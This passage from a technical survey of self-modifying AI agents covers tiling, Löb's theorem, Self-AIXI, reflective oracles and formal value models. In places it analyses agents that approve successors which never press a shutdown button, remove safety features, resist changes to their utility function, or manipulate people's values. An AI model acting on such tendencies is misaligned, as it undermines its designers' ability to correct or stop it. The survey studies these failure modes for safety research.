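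*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a similar idea. Its program accepts a successor if it can prove that the successor won't lose in fewer steps than the program itself would. The program trivially accepts a copy of itself. As before, the proof that it never loses relies on assuming, from outside the system, that the program's proof system is sound.

The new definition of "good" works because every program has to take the chocolate straight away. If we adapt it to the button, a program is good if it presses now or accepts only provably good successors. Suppose a program N never presses and always installs itself. Then N is good if and only if the theory proves that N is good. The theory therefore proves "if N is provably good, then N is good", and by Löb's theorem it proves that N is good. An agent with this standard would approve N as a successor, even though N never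 presses the button.

A more immediate limitation listed in the post is that its program rejects a successor that acts after proving only that a safety proof exists. To accept such a successor, the program would again have to trust its own theory in general.

### Leaving the top level fixed

An agent that never replaces its own verifier seems to avoid these problems. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Abram Demski's call for people to work on tiling, one participant suggests assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm. The system below that level could still become very powerful, and its good properties might be easier to prove.

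*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) shows how this can work in practice. The agent rewrites its own tools and its procedure for finding proofs, but a trusted copy of Lean checks each proof to determine whether the agent has solved the problem. Lean doesn't have to prove its own soundness, because the people who run the system take that on trust. This is enough to guarantee the agent's theorems, but most decisions don't come with a statement that a fixed program can check.

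The reply in the discussion is that designers who don't understand what a learning algorithm has produced can't rule out "inner agents" with their own opinions about self-improvement. Results about what the algorithm eventually converges to don't help, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The first participant answers that a good enough guarantee for the whole system would have to cover its parts as well. This is true, but then the fixed top level doesn't provide the guarantee by itself. Demski argues in the post that safety features should be ones the AI would choose to keep, since a system that would remove them given the chance is "effectively in a fight" with its designers.

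An earlier reply in the same discussion drops the requirement that the agent prove each of its actions safe. It proposes instead proving safety properties of the system as a whole, including that these properties tile, and describing the agent as maximising expected value.

### Expected utility instead of proof

An agent can believe with probability 0.99 that its successor's conclusions are true. Because this belief is not the soundness schema, Löb's theorem doesn't turn it into a contradiction. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, but he gave no design that tiles. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives up exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

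In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify that version. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation.

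A standard example shows why this matters for self-modification. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $10. After tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. An agent that reconsiders after seeing heads will refuse, so before the flip it has a reason to rewrite itself into one that will pay. An updateless agent pays after heads without needing to be rewritten.

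In one version of the theory, the agent chooses an entire policy at once. Demski and colleagues show that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust a decision it hasn't already made.

The other version chooses one action at a time, and it can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice and doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that its other choice will be red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red. But if it could press green and force its other choice to be green, it would get $10. This agent has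 good reason to modify itself, so a tiling theorem has to exclude such cases.

In their main theorem, Demski and colleagues consider an action m that changes what the agent will do after exactly one other observation, forcing it to take the action b there. They also suppose that every such m has a harmless double, which looks the same from outside but modifies nothing, like a robot that only pretends to use a soldering iron on its circuits. The proof then has five steps:

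1. m is worth exactly as much as its double would be if the agent were going to take b anyway. They call this fine-grained fairness, and it is closely related to modification-independence.
2. That value is no higher than the value of the best pair of choices for the two observations, where the first choice modifies nothing.
3. The agent expects at least this much if its second choice is "whichever action belongs to the best pair", even if it doesn't know which action that is. This assumption is called faith in joint argmax.
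4. The agent is certain that its decision rule will pick that same action after the second observation. The two-button case violates this assumption.
5. The agent is certain that it will follow its decision rule. Some action without self-modification is therefore worth at least as much as m.

The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, and it needs to know only how it will decide, not what. This meets the Vingean principle, though Demski and colleagues admit that step 3 nearly violates it. They compare that step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call their results mathematical sketches and the limits on self-modification "obviously severe".

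All the values in this theorem come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. Faith in joint argmax allows the agent to overestimate its later choices. An agent that always expects to press the button at the next step, and doesn't mind the delay, has no reason to modify itself. It may wait forever, so the theorem doesn't rule out the procrastination paradox.

### Weakening the assumption about future choices

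*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its future choice by up to ε. The error doesn't grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The imperfect optimisers described earlier could lose more with each rewrite along a chain of successors, but here one modification can't trigger another.

The paper then replaces the fixed ε with the error of an agent that learns. The agent tests hypotheses that predict a certain reward for an action and tracks whether the action yields it. Under suitable conditions, the agent's average error tends to zero, and so does the average strength of its preference for self-modification. The paper also shows that the agent's errors about which action is best and whether it will follow its rule vanish on average.

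An agent's average error can tend to zero even if it keeps making mistakes forever. Suppose the agent strongly prefers a harmful rewrite at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). After 10,000 steps it has made 100 such mistakes, or 1%, and the share keeps falling. This would be an excellent record for ordinary actions, but if the rewrite is irreversible, the first mistake does permanent harm.

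This result requires either a structural assumption or a commitment to explore. The main structural assumption is that the agent's action after one observation carries no information about its action after the other. With exploration, the agent must try every pair of actions infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of steps. It doesn't have to try the modifications, because fairness makes each of them worth exactly as much as a pair whose first action modifies nothing. However, the paper assumes the commitment to explore, and its theorem covers only changes to a single choice, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would keep exploring if it could rewrite its whole learning procedure.

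*Understanding Trust* also assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions modify it and that those modifications always succeed. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski (2026) says that a follow-up, *Communication & Trust*, drops this separate class of actions and gives every action some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski describes a newer project about when one learner should trust another, with one learner representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress.

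The five-step proof has another gap because it nests the agent's expectations, so that the agent must predict what its own expectations will lead it to do. Reflective oracles make such beliefs consistent, but they also let the agent look up what its successor will do. As Demski points out in *Seeking Collaborators*, trust is easy for an agent that can foresee everything its successor will do.

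## Modelling an agent that predicts its own behaviour

An agent that can't prove what its successor will do may still be able to predict it from experience. In several recent models, the agent is uncertain about its own future actions and learns about them by observing what it does, instead of selecting its next program from a list.

### A belief about one's own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that holds two beliefs. One, ξ, assigns probabilities to percepts, like the belief in the standard model. The other, ζ, assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions and is a weighted average over a class of candidate policies. After every action, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

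The agent takes the action with the highest value:

Q(h, a) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(hae) ]

This resembles the standard equation, but the agent optimises only its current action and uses ζ to predict its later ones. V(hae) is now the expected discounted utility if ζ supplies all later actions and ξ all later percepts.

Suppose the agent in the work-and-idle world knows the environment and considers two candidate policies equally likely. The diligent policy works with probability 0.9 at every step, and the lazy one with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the diligent policy is worth 7.2 and the lazy one 0.8. If the agent works, the weight of the diligent policy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so working is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 6.7. If it idles, the weight of the lazy policy rises to 0.9, so idling is worth only 1.3. The agent therefore works, and after two steps of work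 it is 99% confident that it is diligent.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected shortfall from AIXI tends to zero, given two conditions that appear in the first and last steps of the argument:

1. If the agent's actual policy is among the candidates, ζ's forecasts converge to what the agent really does.
2. The agent always takes the best action given its forecast. Once the forecast matches its behaviour, changing a single action can't improve its value.
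3. A policy that no such change can improve is close to optimal, provided that it is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on what would happen after actions the agent doesn't take.

Self-AIXI reaches good behaviour without planning ahead. After each improved action enters the history, the agent updates its self-model ζ to predict such actions, then uses the updated predictions to choose its next action.

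The example shows why the agent's own policy has to be among the candidates. The agent works at every step, which neither candidate does. Its forecast converges on the diligent policy, so it will value working at 0.8 + 0.9 × 7.2 ≈ 7.3 forever, although the true value is 8. The error is harmless here, but it could change the agent's choice if the options were closer in value.

### A changed successor as a forecast

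Unlike a realistic agent, Self-AIXI doesn't need to know which policy each name stands for. One of its candidate policies might be "work until there is a radiation leak, then act at random". This single function describes the agent before and after the change. The agent can use it without reading the new program or knowing whether a virus, a technician or its own edit caused the change.

For example, an agent that has learned about the fault that turns W into I forecasts a value of 4.2 if it carries on and 7.2 if it pauses to shield its memory, so it pauses. The hard part is learning about the fault in time. If the fault is permanent, the agent's first experience of it comes too late to help, so it has to base its forecast on temporary damage, on watching other agents, or on its initial belief.

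*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) considers a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's alternative, self-reflective AIXI, has a single belief about the whole sequence of actions and percepts, and chooses only its next action. Its history contains the actions the robot actually carried out, so it can learn that it misbehaves in certain rooms and avoid them.

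Wyeth argues that the agent's forecasts of value converge to the true values if its belief covers the actual policy, environment and type of corruption, and if the corruption always leaves every action with at least some minimum probability. But if the corruption reliably swaps two actions, the agent doesn't compensate, so it selects the action it wants and the robot performs the other one.

### Why a perfect predictor falls outside its class

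Cantor's diagonal argument also limits what a program can predict. If a program P correctly predicts every policy in some class, the class can't contain an agent that runs P on itself and does the opposite. An agent that maximises utility may behave the same way if it plays a game that rewards being unpredictable. Even without such a game, an agent that averages over a class of policies usually needs more computing power than any policy in the class.

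In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates it with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The example starts with the class of all policies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any belief about these policies is also in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside the class.

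Adding the missing policy to the class doesn't solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that enlarging the class changes the agents' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may be missing from the larger class too.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle, O, answers questions of the form "does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program T may flip coins, and it may itself consult O. Leike and colleagues require the following for every T, x and p:

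- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers no.
- In all other cases, O may give either answer or choose at random. This happens when the probability is exactly p, and it can happen when T sometimes runs forever.

Let 1 stand for work and 0 for idling. The contrarian agent now asks O whether it works with probability greater than 1/2. It idles if the answer is yes and works if the answer is no. If q is the probability that O answers yes, the agent works with probability 1 − q, and there are three cases:

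- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, O must always answer yes. The agent then never works, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, O must always answer no. The agent then always works, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q equals 1/2, O may randomise, and answering yes half of the time is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore answers this question with a fair coin flip.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The class of policies that a program can compute with such an oracle contains every computable policy, and also optimal policies for a wide range of beliefs about the class itself. To choose between two actions, an agent in the class queries the oracle about which is better. If they are equally good, the answer is random, but then the choice doesn't matter.

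Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper did not correctly formulate or prove a solution to the game theorists' original problem, and they provide one. They also show that the class contains Self-AIXI's policy if Self-AIXI breaks ties at random. Catt and colleagues had assumed that such a class exists but hadn't constructed one.

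Using the oracle in games requires a strong assumption, that all players consult the same one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate players but sensible for one agent that predicts itself.

### An agent that never learns that it can swim

The requirement that Self-AIXI be sensible off-policy is harder to defend. Roughly, the agent's expected shortfall from the best policy must be only slightly larger after the most damaging available action than after the action it actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shortfall must be less than 11% larger.

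Wyeth objects that this "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives an example in which it fails. An agent lives on an island and would be better off on a neighbouring one. It could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, swimming across is worth 6.5 and sinking is worth 0. The agent will then jump in only if it is at least 77% confident that it will swim. A less confident agent stays, and never finds out that it would have swum. Its forecast is correct for everything it does, and no single change of action looks like an improvement, but the best plan requires two actions in a row, jumping in and then swimming.

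An agent that planned all its later actions would jump, but it couldn't allow for radiation corrupting those actions. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off like this is unavoidable. Wyeth also proposed a simpler condition, that the agent be nearly certain it will keep following its own decision rule. He offered a proof that an agent meeting this condition is nearly optimal. A later edit marks the theorem as broken, because the agent can still undervalue actions it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

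*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repairs Self-AIXI's convergence result by making the agent act at random on a small fraction of its steps. The islander then jumps in sooner or later and learns what it does after that. The agent's shortfall eventually stays below a limit that depends on how often it explores, and the proof doesn't need the off-policy condition.

However, the theorem compares the agent only with the best policy from its current situation. If a random action kills the agent, even the best policy has zero value from then on, so the shortfall is zero. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents meeting similarly strong optimality standards "die with certainty".

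### Universes that contain the agent

Self-AIXI updates its two beliefs separately, since percepts change only ξ and actions change only ζ. The embedded Bayesian agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have a single belief, ρ, over what the paper calls universes. A universe gives the probability of every action and every percept, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns and how other agents predict it. A universe in which a technician replaces W with I at step ten is one such hypothesis. Both actions and percepts change the universes' weights in ρ.

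The simplest of these agents uses the same decision rule as Self-AIXI, with ρ predicting all later actions and percepts. The paper also defines an "embedded best response", which optimises all later actions instead of using ρ's predictions of them. That agent cannot treat a changed successor's behaviour as something to predict, so the first agent's one-step rule is more relevant to self-modification.

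The main theorem on prediction assumes only that ρ gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The agent's predictions of the entire future then converge to the truth with probability 1. The truth includes the agent's own behaviour, which depends on ρ, so the assumption is another version of the grain of truth. The paper satisfies this assumption in two ways, with reflective oracles and with a new universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

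Another theorem shows that embedded Bayesian agents in repeated games converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what it observes. But its beliefs about actions it never takes can stay wrong forever. The paper describes an agent convinced that any departure from its current policy would be disastrous. If it believed this about rewriting its code, it would never try a rewrite, so it would never discover its mistake.

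How much the single joint belief adds is debatable. The paper calls Self-AIXI fundamentally decoupled from its environment. Wyeth argues that, with a reflective oracle, the joint belief and the two separate beliefs give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is embedded. These views are compatible, because a constant factor stops mattering once there is enough evidence but can change a choice that the agent faces only once.

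### Evidence or intervention

The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself is such a choice. In the paper's version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to its copy making the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of 2p, and defecting has an expected value of p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p. With p = 0.9, the values are 1.8 and 1.2, so the agent cooperates.

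This calculation treats the agent's action as evidence about the copy. If the agent instead treats its action as an intervention, which can't affect the copy's choice, it uses the same probability q that the copy cooperates for both actions. Cooperating is then worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q, so defecting is always better by 1. Philosophers call the two approaches evidential and causal decision theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the evidential approach because it makes cooperation possible, and because current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions.

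The same question arises when an agent predicts only itself. Wyeth and colleagues notice that one of Catt and colleagues' equations uses the weights of the candidate policies from before the latest action, which treats the action as an intervention. They think this was probably unintended. For the agent that might be diligent or lazy, using the earlier weights changes the value of working from 6.7 to 4.4 and the value of idling from 1.3 to 3.6, so the agent still chooses to work.

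But suppose that today is a holiday on which idling earns 1. If the agent treats its action as evidence of how it will behave later, it values idling at 2.3 and working at 6.7, so it works. If it treats its action as an intervention, it values idling at 4.6 and working at 4.4, so it idles. Idling is better, because both versions of the agent will work on every ordinary day whatever they do today. The evidential agent gives up part of today's reward only to get evidence that it is the kind of agent that works.

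Both approaches count the damage that an action causes, but they differ in how they treat an action that is only evidence of damage. This difference can affect decisions about self-modification. Suppose the agent believes that whenever it idles, there is a 50% chance that a fault has already replaced W with I. The evidential agent then treats pausing to shield its memory as evidence of the fault, which lowers the value of pausing from 7.2 to 3.6. Carrying on has a value of 4.2, so the agent leaves its memory exposed.

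A more accurate self-model would help, since an agent that knows why it is pausing wouldn't take the pause as a sign of a fault. But the better an agent predicts itself, the less probability it gives to actions it will reject, and it must still estimate their consequences. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* requires every action to keep some positive probability, so that these estimates are at least defined. Learning can still drive some of these probabilities very close to zero, and Wyeth lists what happens then as an open problem.

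### Predicting value directly

An agent can also predict how well it will do without predicting its actions. Hibbard (2015) proposed an early design of this kind in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. An agent with limited computing power can't calculate what it would do with more, but it can learn from experience how its results improve as its resources grow. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, whose ratings rise with search depth predictably enough to estimate an improved program's strength before building it.

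After every step, Hibbard's agent gives each past step a value, which is the discounted sum of the utilities from that step onward, scaled up as if they had repeated forever. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the last three percepts were "done", "done" and "not done", with utilities 1, 1 and 0. The first of these steps then has the value (1 + 0.9 + 0)/(1 − 0.9³) = 7.0. The agent adds these values to its history and looks for the most probable program that could have produced the result, favouring short programs. It then takes the action for which this program predicts the highest value. Because the agent never simulates its own later decisions, the design makes "no assumption about the form of the agent in the future".

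The values of recent steps are unreliable. In the example, the last step's value is 0, but it would have been 10 if that one piece of work had succeeded. Hibbard doesn't prove that the predictions converge.

Hibbard also found that this agent might have a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose its utility function reflects what people value, and its design regularly updates its record of those values. If it scores all its actions by the values people hold at one fixed time, it may delete the updating step, much as a realistic agent resists a change to its utility function. Hibbard proposes scoring each past action by the values people held just before it, and giving 0 to actions that raised the score by changing people. Whether this prevents future manipulation depends on how well the agent generalises from its past, and Hibbard expects at best statistical confidence that it will.

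Kim and Lee's main agent, AIQI, is similar, but they prove a bound on its performance. AIQI predicts the total reward over a fixed number of steps, and records each total only after receiving all the rewards in it. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but occasionally acts at random. If its predictor satisfies a grain-of-truth condition, then with probability 1 the agent's shortfall from the best policy eventually stays below any chosen limit. For a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of one tenth of the maximum value, predicting 66 steps ahead and acting at random once in a thousand steps is enough.

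Kim and Lee don't model self-modification. Damage to the agent would affect its rewards, so its predictions could in principle take it into account, but the theorem assumes that the same policy chooses every action. They also prove that AIQI can go on choosing badly if another policy generates its history, even in environments where some agent could learn to act optimally from that history. This is because AIQI learns the value of each action followed by the other policy's choices. A successor that inherits its predecessor's records starts with the same problem. If the predecessor fetched tools and never used them, the successor will learn from the records that fetching tools is worthless.

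## Checking whether the models agree

The models in which an agent selects its next program appear similar. Everitt and colleagues remark that their policy names correspond to Orseau and Ring's programs or codes and to Hibbard's self-modifying policy functions, with an interpretation that is "similar in all cases". They also call the value functions in Orseau and Ring's first 2011 paper and in Hibbard's paper equivalent to their own realistic value function. They derive neither claim, but the work-and-idle world is small enough to check both claims in it.

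### W, I and S in each notation

After any history h, the three programs return the following:

| Program | Names | Texts | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | ι(W)(h) = (work, W) | c_W(h) = (work, c_W) | π_W(h) = (work, π_W) |
| I | ι(I)(h) = (idle, I) | c_I(h) = (idle, c_I) | π_I(h) = (idle, π_I) |
| S | ι(S)(h) = (work, I) | c_S(h) = (work, c_I) | π_S(h) = (work, π_I) |

The columns have the same pattern, but the second item in each pair is a letter in the first column, a string of symbols in the second and a function in the third. A letter can name anything, so W can install itself without difficulty. The string c_W has to print itself, which requires the same technique that gives a Gödel machine its own description, whereas c_S only has to contain a copy of c_I. As a function, π_W would have to return itself, which is impossible in set theory, so π_W instead stands for a member of the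 matched set Π constructed earlier.

The remark is therefore slightly inaccurate about Hibbard. His functions determine the actions directly, without an interpreter, so they correspond to the policies ι(p) rather than to the names p.

The space-embedded model of Orseau and Ring has no separate place for the action. The program writes "work" somewhere in its proposed text, and the environment writes "done" somewhere in the text it leaves behind, so even W's complete text changes from step to step. In the space-time-embedded model, W is only the first entry in a record of the window's contents, such as "W, blank", then "W, done", then "W, not done".

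*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* uses another notation, in which a successor is the source code that a program outputs when it runs its stored operators on its own source. An edit script lists the changes as instructions such as "at this position, replace these four symbols with 'idle'". W's script is empty. S contains the word "work", and its operators always return a script that overwrites this word with "idle". At the next step, the script overwrites "idle" with "idle", which changes nothing, so the program idles from then on. S's successor behaves like I, but its text is different because it still contains S's operators.

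### A case of agreement

Let c be the code that runs now, c′ the code it proposes, and c″ the code that the environment leaves in place. With o as the last percept and a constant discount factor, the space-embedded value equation is

V(c, h) = Σ₍ₐ,c′₎ c(a, c′ | o) Σ₍ₑ,c″₎ ρ(e, c″ | h a c′) [ u(h a c′ e c″) + γ V(c″, h a c′ e c″) ]

Three assumptions simplify it:

1. The environment installs the proposed code unchanged. Then ρ gives probability 0 to every c″ other than c′, the sum over c″ disappears, and c′ chooses the next action. This is the read-only model.
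2. Percepts and utility ignore the code. Then ρ and u depend only on the world actions and percepts in the history.
3. Computation is free. Every text then produces its full output at every step, so we can define an interpretation map ι that takes each text to a policy. The space-embedded equation already assumes an outside computer without limits, and we only have to add a default output for programs that never finish.

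The derivation also needs two conditions that the remark leaves out. The program must not randomise, and it must be able to read the whole history. Orseau and Ring's 2012 programs receive only the last percept, while their 2011 programs receive the history. With these conditions, what remains is

V(c, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(c′, hae) ], where (a, c′) = ι(c)(h)

This is the realistic recursion, with texts as names.

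Hibbard counts utility from the start of the step rather than the end. His value function is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ E[ v(π′, hae) ], where (a, π′) = π(h)

If we substitute v(π, h) = u(h) + γ V(π, h) on both sides, the u(h) terms cancel. Dividing by γ leaves V(π, h) = E[ u(hae) + γ V(π′, hae) ], which is the realistic recursion. The two value functions rank policies in the same order because u(h) and γ are the same for every policy the agent might follow after h. When Hibbard's agent compares pairs of an action and a next policy, the values themselves are the same as in the realistic equation.

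Orseau and Ring use weights that add up to 1. If we choose the weights (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), their values at the first step are one tenth of the realistic ones:

| Value at the start | W | S | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic recursion | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hibbard's recursion | 7.2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Weights that add up to 1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues use the first two conventions in the same paper. Their definition of an agent's performance starts with the utility of the empty history, so W's performance is 7.2, although its realistic value is 8. The difference doesn't affect their theorems.

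Their remark is therefore correct about value under these conditions, but the translation works fully in only one direction. We can turn any named policy into one of Hibbard's functions. If the policy consults the record of installed names, we use a different successor function for each record. The reverse translation requires a name for every policy in a chain of successors. If only I and S have names, Hibbard's agent can keep π_W and get 8, while an agent that must choose names can get at most 1.52.

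### When the code itself matters

The survival agent in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is identical to the original. Suppose it starts with W and can switch to Program 2, which does needless arithmetic but always works. Keeping W is worth 10 and switching for good is worth 0. In the other two models, both choices have the same value under every utility function, because utility functions there can score only world actions and percepts, which are the same for both programs.

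We could try to repair the translation by giving the agent a sensor that reads its own code. The code is then part of the percept, and the utility function can score it. But the percept now depends on the code, so the belief violates the second assumption, where previously the utility function did.

The models also differ when the environment depends on the text of the agent's file. Suppose "done" always appears after work if the file starts with the letter x, and otherwise appears with probability 0.8 as before. Adding an x to the start of W's file raises W's value from 8 to 10. Everitt and colleagues' model can describe this option if we give the two files different names and let ρ depend on the name. Their realistic recursion still makes sense and matches Orseau and Ring's. Hibbard's model can't describe the option, because both files correspond to the same function.

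Theorem 16, which guarantees that a realistic agent's rewrites are harmless, can fail in such an environment. Suppose the environment responds to the exact text of I. Once the agent has installed I, "done" appears with probability 0.95 after idling and with probability 1 after work. Working once and installing I is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.35, so the agent does it. From then on, I idles, which is worth 9.5, although the initial policy would work in the same situation, which is worth 10. The agent's initial choice was the best available, but it led to a successor that acts worse than the initial policy would have. The proof fails at the step that has the agent take the same world action but keep the initial policy, because here the reward depends on installing I.

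The first assumption fails when something other than the agent can write code. Everitt and colleagues leave this case out and refer readers to Orseau and Ring, but Everitt and colleagues' model can reproduce part of it. If the percept shows when the fault that turns W into I with probability 0.1 per step has happened, the name W can stand for the policy "work until a fault appears, then idle forever". This policy has a value of 0.8/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.2, as in Orseau and Ring's model.

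The imitation depends on naming only policies that idle after a fault, but the model doesn't enforce this restriction. The theorem that lets a modeller add a name for an optimal policy would also allow a name for "keep working after a fault", even if no program can do that on the damaged machine.

### Faster programs, ties and missing programs

In the resource-bounded model of Orseau and Ring, a program that exceeds its computation limits produces default outputs. Suppose the default is to idle and keep the current program, and that after ten steps the arithmetic in Program 2 takes longer than the time limit allows. Program 2 then has a value of 8 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 5.2, while W still has a value of 8. Theorem 16 allows a realistic agent to replace W with Program 2 as a harmless rewrite, but on this machine the replacement lowers the value by about 2.8.

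The same problem weakens an argument that Everitt and colleagues give for their design. They don't want a utility function that penalises all self-modification, because some changes might save computing time without essentially changing behaviour. Their value functions allow such a change but give the agent no reason to make it, since saving time adds nothing to the value. In the space-time-embedded model, by contrast, computation always has consequences for the agent because, as Orseau and Ring point out, an embedded agent can't compute anything without affecting its environment.

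When several rewrites are equally good, the agent needs a rule for choosing among them. Take W and a second file for the same policy that runs just as fast:

- Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties arbitrarily, so it may alternate between the files forever.
- Hibbard's agent changes its policy only for a strict gain, so it keeps what it has. He borrows this rule from the Gödel machine and notes that Orseau and Ring's first paper doesn't specify one.
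- *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* breaks ties between actions lexicographically, that is, in dictionary order. If we apply this rule to actions that contain code, the agent moves to whichever file comes first in the dictionary and stays there.

All three agents get 8, but an observer who counts rewrites would see many, none or at most one, depending on the model. The number of self-modifications is therefore a matter of convention, even when the models agree on every value.

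The models also differ when no program computes the ideal policy. For example, suppose there is a fixed list of machines, and at step n, working succeeds if the nth machine eventually stops, while idling succeeds if it never does. The ideal policy always makes the right choice and is worth 10. Everitt and colleagues can give this policy a name, and Hibbard can include it in his set of policies. The outside computer in Orseau and Ring's space-embedded model could also run it, because they allow code that no ordinary machine can execute.

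No ordinary program has a value of 10 in this world, because it would have to solve the halting problem. But a program can store the first k answers, which guarantees a value of at least 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), or about 8.8 for twenty answers and 9.95 for fifty. For every program there is a better one, so there is no best program unless we limit the length, as Orseau and Ring do for the initial program in their final model. Hibbard's proposition assumes that his set contains the optimal policy, which is false here if the set consists of programs.

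### A policy for one observation

Fallenstein and Soares define a policy as a function from a single observation to a single action, where the action includes the agent's resulting state. Under this definition, the work-and-idle world with three possible programs would have 2 × 3 = 6 actions and 2 observations, and therefore 6² = 36 policies.

The set of policies is finite, and it exists because we fix the actions before defining the policies. Cantor's argument doesn't produce a contradiction, but there are still fewer names than policies. Each action leaves the agent with one policy for the next step, so the agent can reach at most 6 of the 36 in one move. The shortage can disappear only if there is a single possible observation, as in their example of the button that nobody presses, because there are then exactly as many policies as actions.

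They also describe Orseau and Ring's policies as states of the agent at a given time. A state includes the agent's memory, so every new memory counts as a new policy, as it did for the Q-learner that has to store its table in its own code.

If we leave out the chance that the world breaks the agent, Fallenstein and Soares calculate a successor's value in much the same way as the realistic recursion does. Their utilities lie between 0 and 1, so we divide ours by 10, which gives W a value of 0.8.

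Even so, their agent can make different choices, because it only has to prove that an action is at least as good as the default. If the default is to idle forever, the agent may work once and install I, since that gives 0.8 on the original scale and idling gives 0. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy would never do this when it could install W.

### What each model holds fixed

The models differ in which parts a rewrite can reach:

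| Model | What can change | Interpreter and hardware | Law of the environment | Utility that scores a rewrite | Proof theory or acceptance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues, realistic agent | policy or stored utility function | fixed map ι | fixed | the agent's current function | none; the agent maximises value |
| Hibbard | policy | outside the model | fixed | fixed | strict gain only |
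| Orseau and Ring, space-embedded | code and memory | fixed outside computer | fixed | fixed | none |
| Orseau and Ring, space-time-embedded | anything in the world, including the computer | part of the world | fixed | fixed | none |
| Gödel machine | all software, including the proof searcher | fixed by the hardware axioms | described by axioms | the function in force before the rewrite | present axioms judge the rewrite |
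| Fallenstein and Soares | the successor's policy, suggester, default and theory | outside the model | fixed | fixed | the agent's present theory T |
| *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* | text and code around the language model | frozen language model | fixed mix of tasks in the main comparisons | fixed reward | fixed rule |

An entry of "fixed" describes the modeller's equation, which the agent may know nothing about. In Orseau and Ring's models, for example, an agent could delete every evaluator in its memory without changing the function that scores the deletion.

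If the interpreter can change, something else in the model has to stay fixed to describe how it changes. Suppose a hardware update swaps the meanings of W and I. An agent that then installs W and expects 8 will get 0. To value the rewrite correctly, the agent has to know how the interpreter will change. Everitt and colleagues' equation can't include this information because it keeps the interpreter ι fixed. The space-time-embedded model treats the update as one more event in the world, and ρ, which stays fixed, gives it a probability.

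Hibbard recognises that his framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation. An agent might still change its hardware to gain computing power or better senses, so he suggests that the agent include its own implementation in its model of the environment. That would put the interpreter in the environment, as in the space-time-embedded model.

### Perrier's argument

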